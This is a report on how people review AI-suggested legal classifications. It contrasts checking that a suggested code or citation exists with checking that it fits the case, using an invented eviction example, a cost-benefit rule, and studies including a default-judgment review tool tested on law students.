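# Human review of AI-suggested legal classifications: automation bias, and checking relevance versus checking existence

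## What reviewers of suggested legal labels are asked to check

Courts, legal aid offices, government agencies and law firms label their cases. A label may be a code for the client's type of problem, the statute behind a criminal charge, the issue on which a judgment turns, or a mark showing that a procedural requirement has been met, such as proof that the defendant received the court papers. Clerks, paralegals and lawyers used to choose these labels by hand. Some offices now have software that reads the file and proposes a label, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. The quality of that review depends partly on how readily the reviewer follows automated advice, which people tend to trust too much, and partly on the kind of mistake in the label, because different mistakes need quite different checks.

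### Case management systems and their labels

A case management system is a database where a legal organisation records who each client is, what their problem is, who is handling the case and what has to happen next. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) distributes federal money to civil legal aid organisations in the United States, and LSC's *CSR Handbook 2017* (2017) requires each of them to have such a system. The system must let staff report cases by funding source, jurisdiction and office, and search for duplicates. Every closed case gets one numeric "legal problem code" from a list divided into ten categories, such as 31 for custody and visitation or 51 for Medicaid.

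Other organisations use different labels. A criminal court records the charge and the statute. A law firm preparing documents for the other side in a lawsuit marks whether each one is responsive (within the opponent's request) and whether it is privileged (a confidential exchange between lawyer and client, which the firm may withhold). The software that suggests labels also varies, from the intake classifier FETCH, which sorts people's accounts of their legal problems, to a Los Angeles tool for default judgments, which courts give against defendants who never answer. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) places legal labels on a scale of difficulty. Sorting cases by broad area of law is near the easy end, while deciding which precedent controls a case is at the hard end, where even experts may disagree.

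The label recorded for a case can determine who takes it. Verified News Network's *Evictions and domestic violence cases expected to top legal aid programs' 2023 caseloads* describes a Miami office where paralegals do the intake and may refer tenants to lawyers who specialise in either private or subsidised housing. The label can also determine how much help the client gets. Indiana Legal Services' *Case Acceptance Guidelines* (2024) list the case types that qualify for possible extended representation, such as representation in court. Some kinds of case are ineligible for LSC money altogether. In many American states, a tenant has only days to answer an eviction complaint, while other civil defendants have weeks, so a system that calculates deadlines from the case type will record the wrong date if the type is wrong.

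The problem type also affects case statistics, because it helps determine what counts as a case. LSC uses case counts in its annual request to Congress. MLSC, a Maryland funder of legal aid, issues its grantees a *Glossary* (2026) under which a divorce with custody and support is one case if one court action resolves it, while the same client's dispute with a landlord is a separate case.

Labels also serve people who search the records years later. *Semantic Categorisation of Judicial Decisions in the Case Law Databases with Recommendations* (Palmirani, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe, goes back to the *Arbor actionum*, a twelfth-century scheme from Bologna for the types of suit in Roman law. Classification still has much the same purpose, which is to let others find a decision, rank it and compare it with decisions on the same topic. HUDOC, the database of the European Court of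 Human Rights, and CURIA, that of the Court of Justice of the European Union, both use a closed vocabulary of keywords for this.

Palmirani lists several ways automatic categorisation can spoil such a collection. A scheme that nobody updates keeps the legal concepts of the date it was made and has no category for a new crime such as stalking. Software that groups similar decisions can hide the contrasting ones. If it finds no topic for a decision, later searches miss that decision ("silence"). Palmirani's remedy is a documented process of annotation and validation by legal experts, and labels from general-purpose chatbots have no authority until such experts have validated them.

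### Automation bias and over-reliance

Validation helps only if the expert checks carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers commission errors, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which a reviewer misses something because the system did not suggest it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes both errors and adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the output.

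Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) note in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that British administrative law forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, for example by applying a departmental policy without considering the individual case. They argue that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks the same rule. The European Union's AI Act requires less. Under Article 14, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), providers must enable the people who oversee a system "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, but this awareness does not give them a method for checking its output.

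Over-reliance is a related term that writers define in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines it as accepting any incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also includes handing a task to a system when one should not. From here on, this report uses a stricter definition, in which over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion that the reviewer would have got right unaided. A volunteer who has never heard of subsidised housing will mislabel a subsidised tenancy with or without software, so accepting the software's wrong label would not count as over-reliance.

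A reviewer who accepts everything from a very accurate system will still have a good record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that this is compliance, because the reviewer has not distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

LSC prohibits its grantees' systems from filling in default values for income, assets, household size, citizenship, immigration status or eligibility, and advises against defaults in other important fields. LSC says a default suggests a particular value and lets staff complete an intake without asking about the subject. A suggested label already in its field when the reviewer opens the record works the same way.

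### Existence, relevance and completeness

Reviewers told to "check the suggestion" may be expected to make up to three checks. In an existence check, they verify that the suggested item is real, such as whether the code is in the official list, a court or legislature issued the cited authority, or the quoted passage is in the file. In a relevance check, they decide whether a real item fits the case, given the facts and the item's legal definition. In a completeness check, they look for labels that should have been suggested but weren't. Skipping either of the first two checks can lead to commission errors, and skipping the third can lead to omission errors.

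An invented eviction case shows how much checking relevance differs from checking existence. A tenant calls a legal aid office because the landlord, a private company, has served notice to leave over "repeated disturbances". A federal subsidy attached to the building pays most of the rent. The disturbances were three visits by the police, whom the tenant had called when a former partner tried to break down the door. The intake worker types notes and uploads the notice and the lease. The office's software allows several codes per intake, though the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) requires a single code when the case closes. The software proposes three codes: 60, "Eviction Defense"; 63, "Private Landlord/Tenant"; and 61, "Federally Subsidized Housing".

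The suggested code for eviction, 60, does not exist. LSC's housing codes run from 61 to 69, and none is for eviction because the list divides housing cases mostly by the kind of housing. The suggestion is still plausible because the case is about eviction. A reviewer can catch the error by looking for the number in the code list, which requires no legal knowledge. The reviewer needs the tenant's file only if the software has also quoted a lease clause in support, since someone must then check whether the lease contains that clause.

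Code 63 is wrong, although it is in the list and seems to fit the first line of the notes, since the landlord is a private company. To catch the error, the reviewer has to open the lease or a rent statement, find the subsidy, and know that a private owner can run federally subsidised housing, which has its own code. The list is little help, since it gives each code only a name and sometimes a short bracket, such as "(Not Foreclosure)", and 63 has no bracket. In an office organised like the one in Miami, the mistake could send the tenant to a lawyer for private tenancies, who may not think of the federal limits on evicting subsidised tenants.

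The reviewer can tell that code 61 fits only by reading the page of the lease that also rules out code 63. The record is the same whether the reviewer read the lease or clicked "accept" on 61 without opening it.

The missing label is 37, "Domestic Abuse". The screen doesn't suggest it, so the reviewer has nothing to accept or reject. They have to read all of the notes for other problems, and may have to ring the tenant to ask why the police came. The reviewer must also know that the label matters because the Violence Against Women Act, a federal statute, bars landlords in subsidised housing from evicting tenants for being victims of domestic violence. Overlapping problems are common in legal aid. Stanford Law School gives the example of a person facing eviction who also has a disability claim, a protection order, unpaid utility liens and worries about immigration status. Omitting a label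 also affects the statistics, because LSC lets an office report advice on a family problem and a housing problem as two cases.

Reviewers checking for completeness can't add a label if the list has no code for the problem, so the case ends up under something like code 69, "Other Housing". Open Law Lab's *How do we make a good taxonomy of legal problems?* (2020) asks whether a problem without a code exists "in the legal community's consciousness and services".

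### Lapsed labels and labels from elsewhere

A repealed provision passes the existence check because a legislature enacted it and its text can be found. To judge whether it fits, the reviewer needs the date of the facts, the date of the repeal and any transitional rule. A section repealed in March will not usually support a claim about events in June, but it may well govern events in the preceding January. The same problem arises in case law. Koenecke and colleagues describe a decision whose wording closely matches a query but which is legally irrelevant because a later decision in that jurisdiction overruled it. Software is prone to such errors when it has no information about time. Palmirani gives the example of a program that follows links between legal concepts and files a case from 2000 under Brexit.

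Codes are also retired, and LSC reused a few of the old numbers when it revised its list in 2008. According to LSC's *CSR Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), code 72 changed from black lung, a miners' disease, to Social Security, and code 5 changed from energy to predatory lending. LSC reused numbers to avoid three-digit codes, and three of them together accounted for only 1,191 cases in 2006, just over 0.1% of the total. It left code 11 empty to prevent a much larger overlap, and the 2017 list still marks it "Reserved". Software trained on files from the 1990s might suggest 72 for a miner with black lung. Because 72 is on the current list, a reviewer who looks up only the number will accept it, and only one who also reads the name beside it will see that the meaning has changed. Cases closed in 2008 had to use the new codes even if they had been opened in 2007.

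A suggested statute can be real but irrelevant because it comes from another jurisdiction. Suppose the software supports its eviction labels with a genuine section of the California Civil Code, but the tenant lives in Indiana. The section is about ending tenancies, and a reviewer who looks it up on the official website will find the same text. Only the name of the state shows that it doesn't apply. Koenecke and colleagues expect a trained lawyer to notice material from the wrong jurisdiction, but they are not confident that members of the public would.

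A code, by contrast, exists only in its own list. Stanford Law School's *Legal Issues Taxonomy (LIST)* is a master list of codes for the legal problems people face in the United States. Its makers saw the need for a table to translate the numbers from the older index they built on. A valid LIST code in an LSC field fails the existence check. Stanford Law School also reports intake forms whose fields mean different things in different counties, so even using the same form doesn't guarantee that a field has the same meaning.

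### Four types of system and their possible faults

Palmirani grades categorisation techniques from one to five. Closed vocabularies and large language models both get four for accuracy, but for transparency and explicability closed vocabularies get five and language models get two. These grades are an expert's judgements from January 2024, not measurements, and language models have improved much since then. It is more useful for a reviewer to know which faults a system can produce, which depends on how it arrives at a label.

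A classifier over a closed list learns from past cases that people have labelled. For a new case, it scores every label in the list, then proposes the highest-scoring one or all those above a threshold. It cannot propose anything outside the list, so a label that does not exist can appear only if the list is out of date. It can still propose labels that do not fit or miss ones that are needed, and raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. Palmirani warns that a training collection made up mostly of commercial law will skew the classifier, and that a statistical model tends to repeat an established pattern after the legislation has changed.

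A language model, which writes text by predicting one word fragment after another, can also choose from a list. Developers may print the list in the model's instructions and tell it to choose an entry, which usually works but does not rule out an invented code such as "60". Or they may enforce the list, by blocking every continuation that does not spell out an entry or by discarding answers that match none. Enforcement prevents invented codes but can make mistakes harder to catch. A model that would have written "Eviction Defense" now has to give the nearest listed entry, perhaps 63. Anyone with the code list could have caught the original mistake, but catching the new one requires the lease and some knowledge of housing law. The list also does not constrain any explanation the model adds, which can still cite a clause the lease does not contain.

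A system that retrieves quoted sources searches a collection of statutes, decisions or case documents and shows the reviewer the passages it found beside the label. Koenecke and colleagues suggest systems that fetch only direct quotations as one defence against made-up text. A passage copied word for word from a sound collection does exist, but it may come from an overruled case or another state. The reviewer also doesn't see what the search missed, so a page of genuine quotations can easily give what Palmirani calls an "illusion of completeness". Many products also pass the passages to a language model, which summarises them. The reviewer then has to compare the summary, and any apparent quotations in it, with the source.

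Open generation does not restrict the model to real items from a list or collection. The model can produce a code that nobody issued, a judgment that no court gave, a real statute that does not apply, or an answer that leaves out half the problem. Researchers call the invented material hallucination, which Koenecke and colleagues define, quoting earlier work, as text that is "nonsensical, or unfaithful to the provided source input". The model can also describe a problem for which the list has no code. For the tenant in the example, it might write "eviction over police calls about domestic violence", which describes the problem better than any single entry in LSC's list, though somebody would still have to convert it into codes 61 and 37.

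## The theory: why one check costs more than the other

In the eviction example, looking up code 60 takes a few seconds, while ruling out code 63 means reading the lease. That difference in effort could lead a careful person to look up every code and still leave most leases unread.

### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose a reviewer wants to lose as little time as possible, counting both the minutes they spend checking and the minutes that mistakes cost later. Checking for a particular fault is then worthwhile when

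q × d × L > c

In this rule, q is the chance that the suggestion has the fault, d is the chance that the check reveals the fault if it is there, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the effort of checking. The table applies the rule to a suggested code, using invented numbers, with L and c in minutes.

| Check | q | d | L | Expected gain (q × d × L) | c | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
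| Existence: look up the code | 0.02 | 1 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Relevance: read the lease | 0.08 | 0.7 | 60 | 3.36 | 6 | No |
| Relevance: read a linked passage of the lease | 0.08 | 0.7 | 60 | 3.36 | 2 | Yes |

Real codes that don't fit are four times as common here as invented ones. But reading the lease takes 6 minutes and saves only 3.36 minutes on average, so a reviewer who follows the rule will skip it. If the software links to the passage about the subsidy and reading that passage takes 2 minutes, the check is worthwhile. Without the link, reading the lease is worthwhile only if more than one suggestion in seven is a real code that doesn't fit, whereas looking up the code is worthwhile if more than one in 240 is invented.

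*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) develops a fuller model in which workers choose how thoroughly to check and must redo the task themselves when they find an error, which reduces the gain from checking. If correcting a code takes 10 minutes, catching an unsuitable one saves 50 minutes instead of 60, and the expected gain from the relevance check falls to 2.8 minutes. The model also separates the worker's interests from the institution's. In a legal aid office, the tenant's interests may differ from both. If L were 600 minutes, to allow for the harm of a badly handled eviction, the expected gain from reading the lease would be 33.6 minutes, which would easily justify the effort. The rule therefore predicts how much reviewers will check given the losses they feel themselves, and this may be much less than their clients need.

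*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in the review of AI-written software. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review becomes rational even for people who intend to be careful. Penalties can make the consequences feel closer, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that over-reliance fell when participants could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) is therefore too optimistic, as a general description, when it says that lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing because sanctions and malpractice claims have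 made it more expensive not to. Sanctions for fabrication also give lawyers little reason to check relevance, because they raise L mainly for the existence check.

The reviewer's estimate of q may be wrong too. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a survey of 380 law students in India, in which those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. The experience may have raised their estimate of q, or they may have found more fabrications because they already checked more. Either way, someone who has encountered an invented citation has learned little about how often real ones fail to fit.

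This makes it harder to call an unchecked label a case of automation bias. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of fault detection, points out that nobody can judge whether people over-rely on a system without first defining how much checking would be optimal. It questions whether it makes sense to spend a lot of effort looking for the one faulty chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI system might have missed. A reviewer who accepts code 63 without opening a long lease may be making a similar calculation. If the same reviewer also ignores a link that takes two minutes to read, the effort of checking is a less convincing explanation.

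Checking relevance can also take almost as long as choosing the label unaided, since both require reading the lease. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj makes a broader version of this argument in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). He hypothesises, as he explains in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), that any gain in efficiency will come with correspondingly more verification work, often leaving AI tools with negligible value. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that the paper has no new empirical evidence for this. The hypothesis is also too general for labels, because an enforced list or a well-chosen link can reduce the work of checking without making the suggestion less useful.

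### Attention, habit and colleagues

Reviewers don't calculate an expected gain for every label, and people who do open the lease can still miss the subsidy. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on automated and decision support systems and explained the results mainly in terms of attention. They found that complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, occurs when people do several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. Complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

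In the cost-benefit rule, inattention lowers d. Suppose a busy reviewer follows the link to the lease but notices the subsidy only three times in ten. The expected gain falls from 3.36 minutes to 1.44, less than the two minutes the reading takes. A manager checking the office's records would see that the reviewer opened the link and might assume the check was sound.

Evidence from medicine doesn't fit either explanation well. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, found that participants missed errors the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect warnings. Harder tasks and interruptions should make checking take more effort and leave less attention for it, but they had no effect on these errors. A single experiment doesn't refute either theory, but this one suggests that fewer interruptions and simpler cases may not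 be enough to prevent such errors.

Reviewers also copy one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a network of people who decide whether to verify AI output partly by watching their peers. In the simulation, making verification easier did not by itself end collective over-reliance, because peers still influenced people's decisions. Making verification visible to others worked better. The results are qualitative and include no data from real offices. Still, even with a link to the lease, a new paralegal whose colleagues all click "accept" has a reason to do the same.

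### Explanations that make checking easier

Software can show reviewers why it suggested a label, for example by highlighting the words in the notes that most influenced it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such explanations help people make decisions only when they make the answer easier to verify. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the software's reasoning.

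Their main example is a maze. The AI predicts whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing the route. A person can check the drawing by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Without it, they would have to trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in mathematics, where finding a solution probably takes very long but checking a proposed one is quick.

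Highlighted words often give no such proof. In another of their examples, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The praise is there, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, which the reader learns only by reading to the end. By contrast, a highlighted sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm does settle where he was born, if the source is reliable.

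Fok and Weld compare 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations brought no clear gain of this kind in the other 24. In three of those, the person and the AI did do better together, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies had reported their results, and another reader might classify some of them differently.

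A maze with three exits, where the AI must say which is nearest, is closer to legal labeling because both tasks require comparing options. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the route to the recommended exit would not help much, since the person still has to find the other two, but that drawing all three routes would. Similarly, a link to the clause that names a private company as landlord would reduce c, but d would fall almost to zero because the clause is consistent with both code 63 and code 61. The reviewer needs the passage about the subsidy to choose between them.

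Detecting an error is also different from correcting it. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly but whose mistakes people can always recognise. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach just 55% with its help, because they must still classify the other 90% of the images themselves. Similarly, a reviewer may correctly find that an AI-suggested code, 60, isn't in the list but replace it with 63, which is also wrong. The hypothetical example above assumes the existence check saves a full hour, which is right only if the reviewer then picks the correct code.

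### Whether an authority supports the claim

Even a perfect existence check leaves most of the legal question unanswered. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that the reliability of a legal statement depends on whether an authority licenses it, a relation they call "warrant". The source must exist, support the statement, apply in the particular legal context, be current on the relevant date, and have the status that the system gives it. A dissenting opinion, for instance, fails the last condition if the system presents it as binding law.

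They give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system could answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A reviewer who looks up only the cited rule will find the 30-day limit the system gave. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask who the parties were, because the same answer would be right if the opponent had been a private company.

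Taranukhin and Shwartz are concerned with written answers, but a label is also a claim. Recording code 63 amounts to saying that the tenant's case belongs under private tenancies. Taranukhin and Shwartz call a claim "consequential" if changing its truth would plausibly change someone's action, deadline or remedy, among other things. A label that determines which lawyer gets the case would meet that test.

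To try out their method, they wrote six difficult prompts and three short answers to each, then assessed 42 pairs of claims and sources. When a source didn't support its claim, it often still existed and was on the right subject, because they had made every default answer cite a real source on the right subject. The exercise shows that an assessor can score existence separately from support, but not how often real systems confuse the two.

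The numbers in the table above are invented, so their time estimates are a useful comparison. For a narrow subject, they expect a first assessor to need 10 to 20 minutes per prompt to mark the claims and link them to sources, and legal review of difficult items to add 20 to 40 minutes. This is more work than checking one code, but 6 minutes for a relevance check seems modest by comparison. They also expect assessors to agree more readily on whether a source exists than on whether it supports a claim by inference. Where the law is unsettled, they would record the disagreement rather than force an answer. This suggests that d may be low for a disputed label, however long the reviewer spends reading.

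### How reviewers of scholarly papers check citations

None of these works timed reviewers on both checks with legal labels, and possibly nobody has. The closest comparison comes from academic peer review, where a cited paper may not exist, or may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more in artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction.

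The interviewees checked the citations behind a paper's central claims, such as the comparison with earlier methods, and skipped background citations when the argument seemed reasonable. This roughly matches the cost-benefit rule, under which reviewers put in more effort where L is larger. It also means that a wrong citation in a plausible paragraph may go unchecked. Some said they could verify little outside their own field, and one avoided strong criticism of work in unfamiliar areas.

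In the survey, 87.7% of reviewers named lack of time as a difficulty, and 63.1% had trouble finding the exact statement in the cited source. When asked what tools they would like, 35.5% mentioned help finding the supporting passage and 7.4% mentioned checking that the citation exists. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more than most about citations. Wanting a tool is also a poor measure of how long a task takes. Even so, these reviewers seem to have found it harder to locate and judge the evidence than to confirm that a paper existed.

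### Closed lists and the time they save

An enforced list makes the existence check unnecessary for the code itself, which leaves reviewers slightly more time to check relevance. In the invented example, it saves a quarter of a minute per label, so a reviewer would need to skip the check on 24 labels to save enough time to read one lease.

Under the cost-benefit rule, reviewers have no reason to move the saved time to checking relevance. Removing the existence check does not change q, d, L or c for the relevance check, so a lease that wasn't worth reading before still isn't. Reviewers move the time only if they have a fixed allowance for each case and use all of it. The list may also turn invented codes into real ones that don't fit. If this happened to all the invented codes in the example, q for relevance would rise from 0.08 to 0.10 and the expected gain to 4.2 minutes. Reading the lease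 would still take 6 minutes, so the reviewer would skip it and accept more wrong labels than before.

An experiment could settle this by giving similar reviewers the same files and the same seeded errors, all real codes that don't fit. One group would use an enforced list, and the other would use a system that also sometimes invents codes. If the list frees reviewers to spend more effort checking relevance, the group using it should open more leases and have a lower undercorrection rate. If that group took less time but had the same undercorrection rate, it would mean the reviewers had just finished sooner.

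### Real items as reassurance

A real code or a working link might also make reviewers less careful, because it makes the suggestion look already checked. David Howorth, a director at the document automation company Avvoka, says in Goodman's 2026 report on legal AI for the *Law Gazette* that invented citations are the most obvious kind of AI error, since a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't". He says a real, plausible clause that is wrong for the matter in hand is harder to spot. Howorth's company sells contract software, but the distinction is sound.

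There is some indirect evidence for reassurance. *VArify* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers in food science, cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even experts could trust incorrect output too much when it came with helpful-looking visualisations. Fang and colleagues found that their interviewees at first assumed citations were trustworthy and became suspicious after finding a mistake. Fang and colleagues also describe a short 1980 letter about addiction among hospital patients, which has been cited more than 1,700 times, often to support the claim that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital settings. Anyone could have confirmed that the letter existed, but this evidently did not prompt the people citing it to ask whether it applied to patients at home.

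In the survey by Fang and colleagues, however, reviewers who considered citations more trustworthy reported checking a wider range of them. Perhaps people who value citations both trust and check them more, so the result doesn't rule out the possibility that citations reassure reviewers into checking less. But it is evidence against a simple rule that trust reduces checking.

A link could reassure reviewers enough to cancel its benefit. In the table, linking to the lease cuts c to 2 minutes and makes the relevance check worthwhile. But if the link also makes the label look better supported, and the reviewer therefore halves their estimate of q from 0.08 to 0.04, the expected gain falls to 1.68 minutes. That is less than the check would take, so the reviewer no longer follows the link. To test for this effect, researchers could add a mark reading "code found in official list" to some suggestions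 at random and change nothing else. All the codes would be real, and the mark would give no information about whether they fit. If reviewers then opened fewer files and accepted more unsuitable codes, reassurance would be the likely cause.

### The cost of proving that something does not exist

Howorth adds that an invented rule is "findable eventually", but finding it may take time because case law has no equivalent of LSC's short code list that everyone can consult. A judgment may be missing from a free database because no court issued it, or because the database is incomplete. Fok and Weld note a similar asymmetry in mazes, where one valid route proves that the exit is reachable, but one blocked route does not prove that every other route fails.

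Liu and colleagues say that checking a citation by hand can take significant time and resources, especially when the case does not exist. They also found that newer models cite less familiar cases, which are harder to verify. The cases GPT-3.5 cited had a median of over 500 citations, while the median for versions of GPT-4o was as low as 105. People without a lawyer often have no access to the commercial databases a lawyer would use. Automated checking also takes effort. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt in their tests.

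"Existence" can also mean several things. Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that a document may exist while the cited provision or quotation does not. One citation that Liu and colleagues examined paired the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the volume and page number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who looked up only the number would have found a real judgment. Confirming a quotation takes longer still, because the reviewer has to find the passage and compare the words.

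The existence check may still be worthwhile. Suppose that confirming a real case takes a quarter of a minute and establishing that one is missing takes 20 minutes. If 2% of cases are invented, the average check takes about 0.65 minutes, still less than the expected gain of 1.2 minutes. The search for a missing case would have to take about 48 minutes before the check stopped being worthwhile. A lawyer reviewing a draft can usually stop much earlier, because they can leave out a citation that they can't find after a few minutes. They will occasionally overcorrect by leaving out a case that was real but obscure. But a judge who suspects a lawyer of fabrication has to be sure that the case does not exist.

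To find out how often checking existence takes longer than checking relevance, researchers would need to time both checks, separating real items from invented ones and short code lists from open collections of case law. They should also record whether reviewers had to prove that an item did not exist or could drop it without proof.

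## Experiments with legal reviewers

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, with about four minutes for each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool that marks each legal requirement in such a case as "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". They compared law students who had the tool with law students who didn't. Students with the tool had to accept or change each recommendation, which is close to reviewing suggested labels. The researchers had established the right answers separately.

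The plaintiffs were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the plaintiff's evidence before a judgment that can lead to deductions from the defendant's wages. The average file has about 55 pages, some of them scanned images.

### How the tool checks its quotations

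The tool converts the file to text and stores it page by page. For each question about the case, it retrieves the four or ten pages that match best, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out the quotations and tables needed for an answer. Ordinary matching software then searches the original file for each of these. It allows slight differences, for instance in spacing, but replaces the model's version with text copied from the file and discards anything it can't find. After this check, the model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer sees each quotation beside the recommendation and can open the page it comes from.

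The software therefore checks that the quotations exist, and the reviewer judges whether a real passage meets the requirement. That judgment can be difficult. For example, the complaint must give the debtor's last address known to the lender that wrote off the debt, and evidence in a sworn declaration must support it. A genuine quotation from the complaint proves only that the plaintiff stated an address. The reviewer also has to find the address in the evidence and check that it is the one the lender had.

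Some errors can get past the matching software. The model writes the explanation itself, so it can misdescribe a genuine passage. It may also recommend "Not Satisfied" because the evidence was on a page the tool never retrieved. No quotation can prove that something is missing from a file, so a careful reviewer would have to search all 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues report that retrieval rarely failed on the cases they used to develop the tool.

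### Accuracy and time

Worledge and colleagues randomly divided 66 law students into two groups. The students received 80 minutes of training, which the researchers designed with one of the court's attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Both groups had the same files and checklist, but only one saw the tool's recommendations and quotations. Three trained research assistants had independently marked each case, taking 14.1 minutes on average, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

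The analysis covers 204 case reviews in each group. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, which implies that a whole case took about 5.8 minutes without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it.

The table shows the results for the seven requirements. The charge-off balance is the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and the chain of title is the series of companies that have owned the debt since then. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences in accuracy or time. The numbers of defects caught are calculated from the published rates.

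| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Time saved | Defects caught without tool | Defects caught with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 88%* | 34%* | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 95%* | 30%* | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92%* | 31%* | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Chain of title | 88% | 93% | 18% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
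| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% | No defects | No defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30%* | No defects | No defects |
| Request consistent with complaint | 90% | 91% | 24%* | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

For the three requirements with significant gains in accuracy, the reviewer has to search several pages for a particular fact. Finding the sworn declaration takes a similar search, and the tool saved time there too, although students rarely got it wrong even without help. Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt is usually in one place, so the tool could save little time. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to verify.

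The chain of title requires more reasoning, because the reviewer must follow the debt from one owner to the next and check the evidence for each transfer. The tool brought no significant gain on this task, although errors fell by 44%, close to the 48% fall for the debtor's address. In an earlier draft of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge and colleagues analysed 217 reviews per group and found a significant time saving on the chain of title. The experiment gives good evidence that the tool helps people find facts, but its value for reasoning is uncertain.

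### False alarms and missed defects

A reviewer can raise a false alarm by rejecting a requirement the plaintiff has met, or miss a defect by accepting one the plaintiff hasn't met. The published rates are detailed enough to calculate how many mistakes of each kind the students made. Each group made 1,428 decisions, 204 on each of the seven requirements.

| | False alarms | Missed defects | All mistakes |
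|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 145 | 22 | 167 |
| With the tool | 77 | 14 | 91 |

Almost nine-tenths of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A likely reason is that a student who can't find an address in 55 pages concludes that it isn't there, while the tool can show them the page where it appears.

Students with the tool also caught 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 without it. Six of the eight additional catches came from one requirement, that the plaintiff must not request more than the complaint asked for. Worledge and colleagues describe this increase as one or two cases, but the rates they report imply six. False alarms on the same requirement rose from 13 to 18, so accuracy hardly changed. The tool seems to have made students more suspicious of these requests in general, whether or not they were defective.

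For the debtor's address, students with the tool caught one defect fewer, which could easily be chance. Such small numbers are unstable. In the earlier draft, students with the tool also caught a smaller share of the defects in the charge-off balance, but in the later version they caught a larger share. The most serious defects, which should prevent a judgment, appeared in only 11 reviews per group. Students caught eight of them without the tool and nine with it.

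### Accepting the tool's mistakes

Based on the tool's accuracy figures, about 106 of its 1,428 recommendations (7%) were wrong. Errors ranged from about five on the sworn declaration to about 27 on the last payment date. Students with the tool made 91 mistakes, slightly fewer than if they had accepted every recommendation. Worledge and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant.

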